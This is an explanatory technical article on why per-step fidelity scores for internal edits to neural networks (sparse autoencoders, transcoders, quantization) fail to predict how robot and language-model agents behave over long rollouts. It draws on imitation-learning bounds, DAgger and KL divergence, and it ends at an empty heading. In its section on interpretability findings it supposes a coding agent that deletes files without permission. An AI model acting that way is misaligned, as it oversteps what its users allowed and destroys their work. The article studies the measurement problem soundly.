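# Why per-step fidelity fails to predict how an internally edited agent behaves over long tasks

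## What is an internal edit, and what does per-step fidelity measure?

An internal edit is any change to a trained neural network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) or its weights (the numbers fixed by training). Researchers make such edits to study how a network works, change its behavior, or make it smaller. They usually judge an edit by its per-step fidelity, which is how closely the edited network matches the original on a single decision, given the same input. This measure is nearly all anyone needs for a network that labels photographs, but it is much less informative about an agent, a system that acts many times and whose actions affect its later inputs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations in a middle layer of the robot policy OpenVLA with reconstructions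 that captured 99.9% of their variance, and the robot's success rate fell from 68% to zero.

### The agent loop

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does. At step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ of it, the policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a new state that depends on that action:

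$$o_t = O(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

For a robot, the observation is a camera image and the action is a small movement of the arm. For a language-model agent, the observation is the text the model is given, including the results of its earlier commands, and the action is the next command. A rollout (also called an "episode" in robotics papers) is one complete run on a task, and the horizon is the number of decisions in that run.

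When an edited policy replaces $\pi$, the edited agent sees the same thing at the first decision as the original would. If it then moves its gripper a centimeter too far to the left, its next camera image differs from the one the original would have received. From then on, the agents differ in their inputs as well as in the edit. The situations an agent reaches through its own actions are its on-policy states, and a difference between the inputs used to fit or test a system and those it receives in use is a covariate shift. An edited agent can produce its own covariate shift by acting. Mathematical bounds exist on how fast the resulting error can grow with the horizon.

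Open-loop evaluation feeds the agent recorded inputs and compares its decisions one by one. Closed-loop evaluation lets the agent run and scores what happens. People prefer open-loop evaluation because one recording works for any number of edits and nobody needs a simulator or a robot. Closed-loop results are also noisy. Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026), in *LoopQ*, calculate that a success rate averaged over 200 robot episodes has a 95% interval of ±4.7 percentage points, and they ran more than 180,000 episodes to compare methods of compressing four policies.

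### Robot policies and the LIBERO benchmarks

Much of the closed-loop evidence comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their builders start with a model already trained on images and text and add a decoder that produces actions. OpenVLA generates each action as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 bins, much as a language model generates words. The policy $\pi_{0.5}$ uses a separate "action expert" network to generate continuous movements in chunks, which were ten steps long in the version that Bukhari and colleagues tested. If the robot carries out a whole chunk before it takes new camera images, the horizon also shrinks, and a 200-step task takes 20 decisions.

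The usual test for these policies is LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with instructions such as "put the bowl on the stove". It has four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) of ten tasks each, and a full evaluation runs every task 50 times, for a total of 2,000 rollouts. Each rollout either succeeds or fails, and those in the Long suite can last 520 steps. LIBERO is a closed-loop test, but an increasingly easy one. The four uncompressed policies in *LoopQ* score between 93% and 98%, so it is hard to tell a harmless edit from a slightly harmful one.

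*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made the tasks harder by varying seven things: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. Scores at the time dropped sharply. OpenVLA-OFT, a successor of OpenVLA that outputs continuous chunks of actions, fell from 97.1% on the original tasks to 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose. Newer policies do better, though a gap remains. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that scores 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% over all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% and 87.8% for another.

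Fei and colleagues also found that OpenVLA-OFT's performance on LIBERO's Object suite hardly changed when they gave it a blank instruction. An edit that wiped out the policy's use of language could therefore pass that suite. LIBERO-plus closes some of these gaps, but its covariate shift comes from outside changes, such as a moved camera. Only rollouts of the edited agent will produce the shift caused by its own mistakes.

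### The kinds of edit

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of one neuron active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to separate such mixtures. It takes an activation vector $h$, computes a longer vector $z$ that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds $h$ from it:

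$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training minimizes $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert z \rVert_1$, so the SAE has to reconstruct $h$ well while using few entries of $z$. These entries are its features, and ideally each one stands for something a person can name. The SAEs for OpenVLA turned 4,096 numbers into 32,768 possible features, with about 64 active at a time. They enforced sparsity by keeping only the largest entries of $z$ instead of using the penalty.

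An SAE that merely reads activations edits nothing. It becomes an edit when a researcher writes $\hat h$ back into the network in place of $h$, and whatever the SAE failed to capture is then gone. Jin and colleagues call the success rate in rollouts with this substitution running throughout the hooked success rate. They also use a gentler intervention, the residual-preserving edit, which changes chosen features from $z$ to $z'$ and adds only the difference that this makes to the reconstruction:

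$$h' = h + \mathrm{Dec}(z') - \mathrm{Dec}(z).$$

Here $\mathrm{Dec}$ is the SAE's decoder, the second of the two maps above. The edit keeps the part of $h$ that the SAE does not reconstruct, so if $z' = z$ the network is unchanged.

Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs a layer's activations, a transcoder reads the input of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the standard blocks of a language model, and predicts the block's output through sparse features. Replacing the MLPs with transcoders produces a replacement model, in which researchers can trace how one feature feeds another. *Circuit Tracing* does this for an 18-layer language model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the version used to study a particular prompt also contains error terms that absorb everything the transcoders get wrong, so it reproduces the original model exactly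 on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, but only for that prompt. An agent's next observation is a new prompt, on which the transcoders make different errors.

Ablation removes a component, such as a neuron or an SAE feature, to find out what it contributed. The researcher sets the component to zero or to its average value over a dataset. Steering pushes the network toward some behavior by adding a vector to its activations. This vector is often the difference between an activation that contains a concept and one that lacks it. Shu and colleagues list toxicity, refusal and flattery among the behaviors that people have steered this way.

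People mostly use pruning and quantization to save memory. Pruning sets weights or whole neurons to zero. Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits. A 4-bit weight can take 16 values, and the simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest one. Quantization cut memory use by a factor of two to three in the robot policies that Bukhari and colleagues ran at low precision. Pruning is also used in interpretability. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) keep only the most active neurons in each MLP, around 50 of them, and compare the resulting replacement model with transcoders.

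A low fidelity score can mean different things depending on the edit's aim. Substitution and compression are supposed to preserve behavior, so any mismatch counts against them. Some mismatch is expected with steering and ablation, which are meant to change behavior, and only the unintended changes are a problem.

### The usual measures

Some measures compare activations at the place of the edit. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the original activation and its replacement over $N$ recorded inputs. It depends on the scale of the activations, so most papers divide by their variance and report the fraction of variance explained:

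$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert h_i - \hat h_i \rVert^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \hat h_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar h \rVert^2}.$$

An FVE of 1 means a perfect match, and always returning the mean activation $\bar h$ gives an FVE of 0. Some papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 1 − FVE. Because FVE uses squared errors, values near 1 make the errors look a little smaller than they are. At an FVE of 0.999, the typical error is still about 3% as long as the typical deviation from the mean ($\sqrt{0.001} \approx 0.032$).

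Other measures compare outputs. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and so does a policy like OpenVLA to every bin. If $p$ is the original's distribution and $q$ the edited network's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p(i) \log \frac{p(i)}{q(i)}.$$

It is zero when the two agree exactly and has no upper limit. It measures how much worse, on average, $q$ predicts tokens drawn from $p$ than $p$ itself does, in units of log-probability. Because vocabularies are large (248,320 tokens for one recent Qwen model), some researchers compute the sum over only the original model's few dozen most likely tokens. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) justifies this by arguing that tokens the model would never produce don't affect what it generates.

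Top-choice agreement is cruder. It is the share of inputs on which both networks rank the same option first:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max p_i = \arg\max q_i\right].$$

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses top-choice agreement alongside KL divergence to check replacement models for language models of four sizes, and finds 98.7% agreement for the smallest. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that the top choice cannot change as long as $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) < m^2/2$, where $m$ is the gap in probability between the original's first and second choices. This limit is about 0.42 when those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.03, but only 0.005 when they are 0.45 and 0.35. So even when the average KL divergence is tiny, the top choice can change at steps where the original's first two choices were almost equally likely.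 For an agent, these may be the steps that determine which course of action it takes.

Loss recovered brings in real text. Cross-entropy loss, written CE, measures how badly a model predicts the token that actually came next. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares the loss with the reconstruction in place to the losses of the intact model and of a model with the activation set to zero:

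$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{reconstruction}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}.$$

Loss recovered depends heavily on the ablation baseline in its denominator. Suppose the original loss is 3.0, and it rises to 3.3 with the reconstruction and to 12.0 with the activation zeroed. Loss recovered is then 97%. Some researchers ablate to the mean instead, which usually does less damage. If that gave a loss of 5.0, the same reconstruction would score 85%. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores that use different baselines. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes a normalized form of KL divergence that also uses zero ablation as the floor. Loss recovered has another limitation. It compares predictions with the text, not directly with the original model's predictions, so two models can have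 the same loss and still disagree about many tokens.

Policies with continuous actions have no token probabilities to compare, so their per-step fidelity measure is action error, the difference between the movements that the original and edited policies produce for the same camera frame.

The edit that scores best on activations may not score best on outputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear correction for their pruned neurons in the language model Gemma 3 4B. It achieved a lower KL divergence than transcoders but left considerably more of the variance unexplained. They interpret this to mean that part of what a transcoder reconstructs doesn't affect what the model does. If they are right, output measures are a better guide to behavior than activation measures, at least for one decision at a time.

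### Whose inputs?

Every formula above averages over a chosen set of inputs. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard benchmark for SAEs, computes loss recovered on 3,200 sequences of web text, each 128 tokens long. The agent-memory study measured agreement on fixed prompts, 50 for each stage and model size. Bukhari and colleagues measured action error on held-out camera frames. Jin and colleagues came closer to the agent's own conditions by fitting their SAEs to activations from 50 rollouts of each task, but the unedited policy produced those rollouts. None of these inputs come from the edited agent, so the scores measure how well an edit works in situations that people wrote down or the original agent reached.

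The same problem arises on a smaller scale within a single decision when researchers replace many layers at once. Each replacement layer can receive either the activations that the original model would have supplied or those that earlier replacements have already distorted. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) calls these the clean-input and error-propagating protocols, and adds a third in which only one layer is replaced at a time. A perfect replacement would score about the same under all three. With an imperfect one, the clean-input score omits the effect of earlier errors on later layers, much as an open-loop test omits the effect of earlier actions on later observations.

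### When a finding carries over to the original agent

Safety researchers edit agents to learn about the agents people actually use, but a finding from an edited agent applies first to the edited agent. Shi and colleagues make this point about transcoders, which stand in for a layer of the model. A connection between two features is a property of the transcoder, and it is a property of the model only to the extent that the transcoder matches the layer it replaces. The method also doesn't bound how much a mismatch could affect its conclusions.

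A team might run a coding agent on a replacement model, ablate one feature, and see that the agent no longer deletes files without permission. This does not by itself show that the team has found the mechanism behind the deletions, because the replacement model may have made the agent so clumsy that it seldom gets as far as deleting anything, which would leave the ablation very little to prevent. The opposite error is also possible, because an edited agent can do harm that the original would never have done. Compression raises the same issue outside interpretability research whenever evaluators test a model at 16 bits and users run it at 4.

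So the two agents have to behave alike over whole rollouts, at least in the respect that the finding concerns, but their movements can differ. Jin and colleagues zeroed randomly chosen features in OpenVLA and found that, when both the edited and unedited runs succeeded, the gripper's path differed by 1.84 cm on average. A per-step measure would count that difference as error even though the robot completed the task both times.

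## How can a small error at each step become a large one over a run?

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a learner picks up a task by copying an expert's decisions. In behavior cloning, the simplest form, the learner trains on recordings by predicting each of the expert's actions from what the expert saw at the time. It then has to do the task alone, and its own actions determine what it sees next. An edited agent is in much the same position, with the original agent as the expert and per-step fidelity as the score on the expert's recordings. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a learner that scores well on the recordings can still do badly on the task, because its total loss can grow with the square of the number of steps.

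### Deriving the quadratic bound

Assume for now that the original policy $\pi$ and the edited policy $\hat\pi$ each pick one definite action in every state. A state includes everything a decision depends on, which for a language-model agent includes the transcript so far. A rollout lasts $T$ steps, each step incurs a penalty between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total penalty of a rollout under $\pi$. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the two policies choose different actions in the state that the original reaches at step $t$. An open-loop test can measure $e_t$ because the measurement requires only recordings of the original.

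Now start both agents in the same situation and let every chance event in the environment turn out the same way for both. They pass through the same states until they first disagree. For the first disagreement to come at step $t$, the original's state at that step must be one where the policies differ, so this happens with probability at most $e_t$. After that, the edited agent may reach states that nobody recorded, and the measured rates put no limit on what it does there. This is covariate shift at its worst. The agent has $T-t+1$ steps left, counting the current one, and each can cost at most 1 more than it would have cost the original. Adding up over the possible times of the first disagreement gives

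$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1).$$

If the disagreement rate is the same $e$ at every step, the right-hand side is

$$e\,\bigl(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\bigr) = \frac{e\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the agent can go wrong, and the other from the number of steps that a single wrong action can spoil.

Open-loop tests often report only the average disagreement over a recording. The bound is then $T^2e$, about twice as large, because the disagreements may come early. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) state this form of the bound for any cost between 0 and 1 in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose the first of 500 decisions is a choice between two corridors, and the edited agent takes the wrong one in half of all rollouts but otherwise copies the original perfectly. Its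 average disagreement on the original's states is 0.5/500 = 0.001. If the wrong corridor costs 1 per step and the right one costs nothing, the expected loss is 250, exactly $T^2e$. In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu, Li and Yu (2020) use a similar environment, with one start state and two states that no action can leave, to show that a quadratic bound of their own is tight up to a constant.

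Language-model agents usually sample their actions, so two policies can differ without having definite choices to compare. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, prove that the $T^2e$ bound still holds if $e$ is the average total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. Xu and colleagues start from the KL divergence instead. They consider tasks with no fixed end, in which a reward counts for less by a factor $\gamma$ with each step of delay. If $\epsilon$ is the average KL divergence on the expert's states and no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

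$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{\epsilon}.$$

Here $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the horizon, so the bound is again quadratic in the horizon. A small KL divergence can still allow a much larger total variation distance, because Pinsker's inequality only limits the distance to at most $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$. An average KL divergence of 0.001 is therefore compatible with a distance of up to 0.022. KL divergence also adds up over the tokens of a command. At 0.001 per token, a 50-token command has a divergence of 0.05, which allows a distance of up to 0.16.

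### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Rajaraman and colleagues describe an environment that comes close to the bound. In almost every state, only the expert's action keeps the agent in play. Any other action sends it to a state that it can never leave and where it earns nothing. A coding agent that deletes the only copy of a file it needs is in roughly this situation. If the learner errs with probability $e$ at each step, independently of earlier steps, its first error comes at step $t$ with probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$, and its expected loss is

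$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e(1-e)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;=\; T - \frac{(1-e)\bigl(1-(1-e)^T\bigr)}{e}.$$

For small $eT$ this is about $eT^2/2$, nearly the full bound.

An edited agent that disagrees with the original on one decision in a thousand ($e = 0.001$) has a $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or about 39%, chance of deviating at least once in a 500-step task, which is close to the limit for the longest LIBERO rollouts. The worst-case loss is $0.001 \times 500 \times 501/2 \approx 125$, a quarter of the maximum. In the environment with no way back, the expected loss is about 107. About 61% of rollouts there lose nothing, and the others lose about 270 steps each on average.

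If each deviation instead takes five steps to repair, at a cost of 1 per step, the expected loss is only about $0.001 \times 500 \times 5 = 2.5$. The environment therefore makes a difference of a factor of 40 or more between two agents with the same per-step score, and the gap widens with the horizon:

| Steps in the rollout | Chance of at least one deviation | Worst-case bound | Expected loss with no way back | Expected loss with five-step repairs |
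|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 39% | 125 | 107 | 2.5 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 5,000 (the maximum possible) | 4,008 | 25 |

The percentages assume that disagreements occur independently. In real edits they probably cluster, for instance whenever a task needs a feature that the edit has damaged. For a given average rate of disagreement, clustering lowers the share of rollouts affected. The worst-case bound holds either way, because its derivation doesn't assume independence.

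The loss can also grow quadratically when mistakes are reversible. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a system predicts a sequence one output at a time. The system errs at a small rate when it reads the correct previous output, but it makes far more mistakes when it reads its own. While the error rate is small, the number of these mistakes grows with the square of the sequence's length. With an error rate of 0.001 and 500 outputs, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 92 expected mistakes, compared with 0.5 when the system always reads correct outputs.

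A LIBERO rollout either succeeds or fails, so a deviation can turn at most one success into a failure, whether it comes at step 3 or step 300. The success rate therefore falls by at most $eT$, which is 50 percentage points in the example, or by at most 39 points if disagreements are independent. This bound is linear in the horizon, but it still allows a collapse. An average of 0.68 disagreements per rollout could in principle have caused OpenVLA's fall from 68% to zero. In a 200-step task, that would mean matching the original on 99.7% of recorded frames. Under further assumptions about how a task is scored and how the learner trains, the bound can be independent of the horizon.

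### The performance difference identity

The quadratic bound is pessimistic because it assumes the worst about everything after the first deviation. An exact formula for the loss exists as well. Let $Q_t^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the expected cost from step $t$ to the end if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the original makes every later decision. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_t^{\hat\pi}}\Bigl[\,Q_t^{\pi}\bigl(s,\hat\pi(s)\bigr) - Q_t^{\pi}\bigl(s,\pi(s)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

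where $d_t^{\hat\pi}$ is the distribution of states that the edited agent reaches at step $t$. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the version for discounted rewards, and Ross and colleagues use the finite-horizon version above in one of their proofs. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, gives a short derivation of the discounted version.

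The formula follows from comparing a series of mixed agents, in which the edited policy makes the first $k$ decisions and the original policy makes the rest. The agent with $k=0$ is the original, and the agent with $k=T$ is the edited one. Raising $k$ by one changes which policy makes a single decision. The edited policy makes every decision before that one and the original makes every decision after it, so the expected cost changes by exactly the difference in brackets, averaged over the states the edited agent reaches at that step. Adding the $T$ changes gives the whole loss.

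The average is taken over the states the edited agent visits, but open-loop tests sample only states the original visits. Recording more data from the original doesn't fix this, because it only estimates the wrong average more precisely. Kakade and Langford call this kind of problem a "measure mismatch". In studying how to improve a policy, they point out that it can look nearly impossible to improve in the states it visits now, even when large improvements are possible in the states a better policy would visit.

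The identity also weights each disagreement by its consequences, which measures such as top-choice agreement do not. In the environment with no way back, the edited agent has not yet fallen at the start of step $t$ with probability $(1-e)^{t-1}$, and an error at that step loses the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. The expected losses add up to the 107 in the example. After the fall every action is equally useless, so further disagreements add nothing. Some terms can be negative, because an edit that changes the original agent's action may help if that action was a mistake. The original is an "expert" only as the standard of comparison, and OpenVLA failed 32% of the time before any edits.

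Kakade and Langford's result holds for any two policies, so the roles can be swapped:

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_t^{\pi}}\Bigl[\,Q_t^{\hat\pi}\bigl(s,\hat\pi(s)\bigr) - Q_t^{\hat\pi}\bigl(s,\pi(s)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

*Of Moments and Matching* (2021) uses both versions to classify imitation methods. The second takes its states from the original's recordings, but measuring $Q^{\hat\pi}$ still requires running the edited agent from those states, because $Q^{\hat\pi}$ is the cost when the edited agent makes all the later decisions. A simulator that can restart from saved states makes this practical, but the test is then closed-loop.

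### Recoverable mistakes

The identity leads directly to a better bound for forgiving environments. Suppose that no single wrong action in any state the edited agent reaches adds more than $u$ to the total cost, provided the original takes over afterwards. Suppose also that the edited agent disagrees with the original at an average rate $\hat e$ in its own on-policy states. Each term of the sum is then at most $u$ times the probability of a disagreement, so, as Ross and colleagues show,

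$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi) \;\le\; u\,T\,\hat e.$$

The loss is now linear in the horizon as long as $u$ does not grow with it. *Of Moments and Matching* defines a similar constant and describes it as roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake. In the environment where the agent cannot recover from a mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic again.

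The five-step repairs in the example correspond to $u=5$. The loss of 2.5 also depends on the edited agent disagreeing with the original no more often while off course than on the original's path. An open-loop test cannot check this assumption. If the disagreement rate in the states the edited agent actually reaches were 2%, the bound would be $5 \times 500 \times 0.02 = 50$, but the open-loop score would still be 0.001. Recovery therefore requires that the environment let the original recover with little added loss, and that the edited agent still behave like the original in the unfamiliar states where recovery starts.

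For policies with continuous actions, such as $\pi_{0.5}$, the bound must use action error instead of the disagreement rate, because two slightly different networks almost never output exactly the same movement. If changing a movement by one centimeter adds at most $L$ to the loss, again with the original taking over, then the identity bounds the total loss by $L$ times $T$ times the average action error in centimeters, measured in the edited agent's own states. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) gives this kind of smoothness as a sufficient condition for recoverability. The bound is useful only when $L$ is modest, and in unstable systems small displacements can grow exponentially.

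### How DAgger trains on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues designed their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), to make the learner accurate in the states it actually reaches. It works as follows:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the current policy act, and save the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of those states.
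4. Add these pairs of states and actions to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds the expert can also take some of the actions, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that a better policy would never reach.

One test of DAgger used a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a track that floats in space. A simple linear controller steered from a small image of the screen, and a human supplied the correct steering. Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were all alike and contained almost no examples of returning to the middle of the track. DAgger collected one lap of about 1,000 frames per round, and after 15 rounds its controller never fell off the track.

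In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned controller never learned what to do when right up against one, and it often got stuck there. DAgger's controller also got stuck in early rounds, but DAgger then added those states to the training data, labeled with the expert's actions. The controller eventually covered about 3,000 units of distance per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

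The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the system reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. Training with correct previous letters gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. A system that ignored the previous letter reached 82%. Ross and colleagues note that the previous guess is only a small part of the input, and most of the rest is an image of the letter, which earlier mistakes can't change. Covariate shift matters less when much of the input stays correct regardless of the system's earlier mistakes.

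DAgger guarantees that, after enough rounds, at least one of its policies has a loss of at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon_N$ is the average error of the best available policy on the states collected over all $N$ rounds. This bound grows linearly with the horizon $T$ if mistakes are recoverable. But if no available policy can copy the expert in those states, $\epsilon_N$ stays large and the guarantee is of little use.

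### When asking the expert does not help

Ross and Bagnell had shown that a particular bad imitator can suffer a quadratic loss, but their example left open whether a better algorithm could avoid it. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in that example behavior cloning copies the expert perfectly after seeing a single recording. They then proved a more general result. For any learning algorithm there is an environment with $|S|$ states in which, after $N$ rollouts, its expected loss is at least of order

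$$\frac{|S|\,T^2}{N},$$

up to the maximum possible loss of $T$. Behavior cloning achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic, so in the worst case no algorithm does better by more than a constant factor.

The proof uses the environment with no way back. At each step, the learner has a chance of order $|S|/N$ of meeting a state for which it has no example and must guess. The probability that it has gone wrong by step $t$ is therefore about $|S|t/N$. Summing these probabilities over all $T$ steps gives a total that grows with $T^2$.

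The lower bound holds even if the learner can ask the expert for the right action in any state it visits during training. A learner that departs from the expert's advice lands in the dead end and learns nothing useful from the expert for the rest of the rollout. It does best to follow the expert throughout, which produces the same data as a recording of the expert. DAgger therefore can't beat behavior cloning in the worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives another example in which asking the expert online saves at most a logarithmic factor.

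These results describe the worst case, and many tasks, such as the kart's, are easier. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* credits earlier work with showing that asking the expert questions can greatly reduce the data a learner needs when the expert can recover from mistakes with little loss in performance. Knowing how actions change the state also helps. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) show in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that this knowledge can reduce the growth in error from $T^2$ to $T^{3/2}$, because the learner can work out how to get back on course.

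### How far an edited agent resembles an imitator

The quadratic bound and the identity apply directly to edited agents because neither derivation depends on where $\hat\pi$ came from. $\hat\pi$ could be a trained imitator, a network with 4-bit weights, or a policy that runs on SAE reconstructions. The lower bound applies less well because it concerns a learner that has to predict the expert's actions in states missing from its training data. Researchers who edit a network still have the original and can run it on any input.

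This makes the right measurement easy to take. While the edited agent acts, the original can process the same observations without controlling anything, and $\hat e$ is the share of steps on which it would have acted differently. The human in the racing game had to supply the correct steering for every frame, whereas here each label takes one extra pass through a network and comes with a full probability distribution. With a language model, the original has to reread the transcript from the beginning, because the edited network computed the activations stored from earlier steps. The comparison still requires rollouts, and $\hat e$ measures only how often the two disagree. Measuring how much the disagreements hurt performance requires handing control back to the original at some of those points and seeing how well it finishes.

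The analogy is weaker for repairing the edit. An imitator is trained to match actions, and DAgger's guarantee requires a training loss that is at least as large as the disagreement rate. SAEs are trained to minimize reconstruction error, which doesn't bound the disagreement rate. Researchers could still use DAgger's procedure and refit an SAE on activations from the edited agent's own rollouts. This should improve reconstruction in those states, but the guarantee would not apply unless the training objective also penalized changes in the agent's actions. Simple rounding of weights doesn't fit anything to data, so it has no training set to extend.

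An edited network may also be unable to copy the original, whatever data it is trained on. A network with 4-bit weights can represent only some of the functions that the 16-bit original can, and an SAE with 64 active features can't reproduce every activation exactly. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that can't represent the expert's policy. Earlier work had assumed that they could, and without that assumption it may be impossible to stay on the expert's path. The paper defines a condition, "reward-agnostic policy completeness", under which efficient algorithms still avoid quadratic growth in error. If an edit doesn't meet such a condition, DAgger would still find the states that cause trouble and the original would supply the right actions, but the edited network might be unable to produce them.

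## When do errors stay small, and when do they grow exponentially?

Quadratic growth is the worst case for an agent that chooses from a fixed list of actions, and in many tasks errors grow more slowly. For a robot whose movements vary continuously, the worst case is exponential growth, which can start from a deviation of a fraction of a millimeter. The actual growth depends on the environment and on how the edited agent behaves once it has left the original agent's path. How much anyone can predict from recordings depends on how they measured the per-step error.

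### Adding up the KL divergence over a rollout

Some open-loop scores do limit what can happen in closed loop. The probability that the original agent produces a complete rollout $\tau$ is a product of policy terms and environment terms:

$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(\tau) = P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The formula for the edited agent has $\hat\pi$ in place of $\pi$ and the same environment terms, which cancel when one probability is divided by the other:

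$$\log\frac{\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(\tau)}{\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}(\tau)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\hat\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Averaging over the original's rollouts gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\mathbb{P}^{\pi}\,\|\,\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}\bigr) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_t^{\pi}}\Bigl[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

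*Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves this for generated text, and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) expresses the divergence between whole responses as the same sum. The right-hand side uses only states that the original agent reaches, so it can be measured without running the edited agent. The sum includes only tokens that the agent generates. When a coding agent opens a file, for example, the file's contents are excluded because they come from the environment.

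Suppose an edit causes an average divergence of 0.001 nats per token (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Over 100 tokens, that adds up to 0.1 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome, such as success or the deletion of a file, changes by at most $\sqrt{0.1/2} \approx 0.22$, or 22 percentage points. An outcome that the original never produces can occur in at most $1-e^{-0.1}$, or 9.5%, of the edited agent's rollouts. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each token and adding up the results gives a limit of 2.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1.

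Over 15,000 tokens, the same edit accumulates 15 nats. Pinsker's bound on total variation distance is then 2.7, but that distance can never exceed 1, so the bound has been uninformative since it reached 1 at 2,000 tokens. The agent may still succeed, because the 15 nats could consist entirely of different variable names and phrasing. The bound also requires the average divergence on the original agent's own rollouts, not on web text.

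Small divergences can arise without any deliberate edit. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies training systems that generate text with one program and compute updates with another. The programs use different numerical formats and routines, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. For 4,096 tokens with a divergence of at most 0.0001 nats each, the classical quadratic bound on the resulting error in the training objective is 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the summed divergences lowers the bound to 35, which is still too large to be informative. The difference in success rate under the two programs' probabilities is simpler to bound. By the chain rule, the total divergence is at most 0.41 nats, which limits that difference to 45 percentage points.

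### Counting rollouts instead of steps

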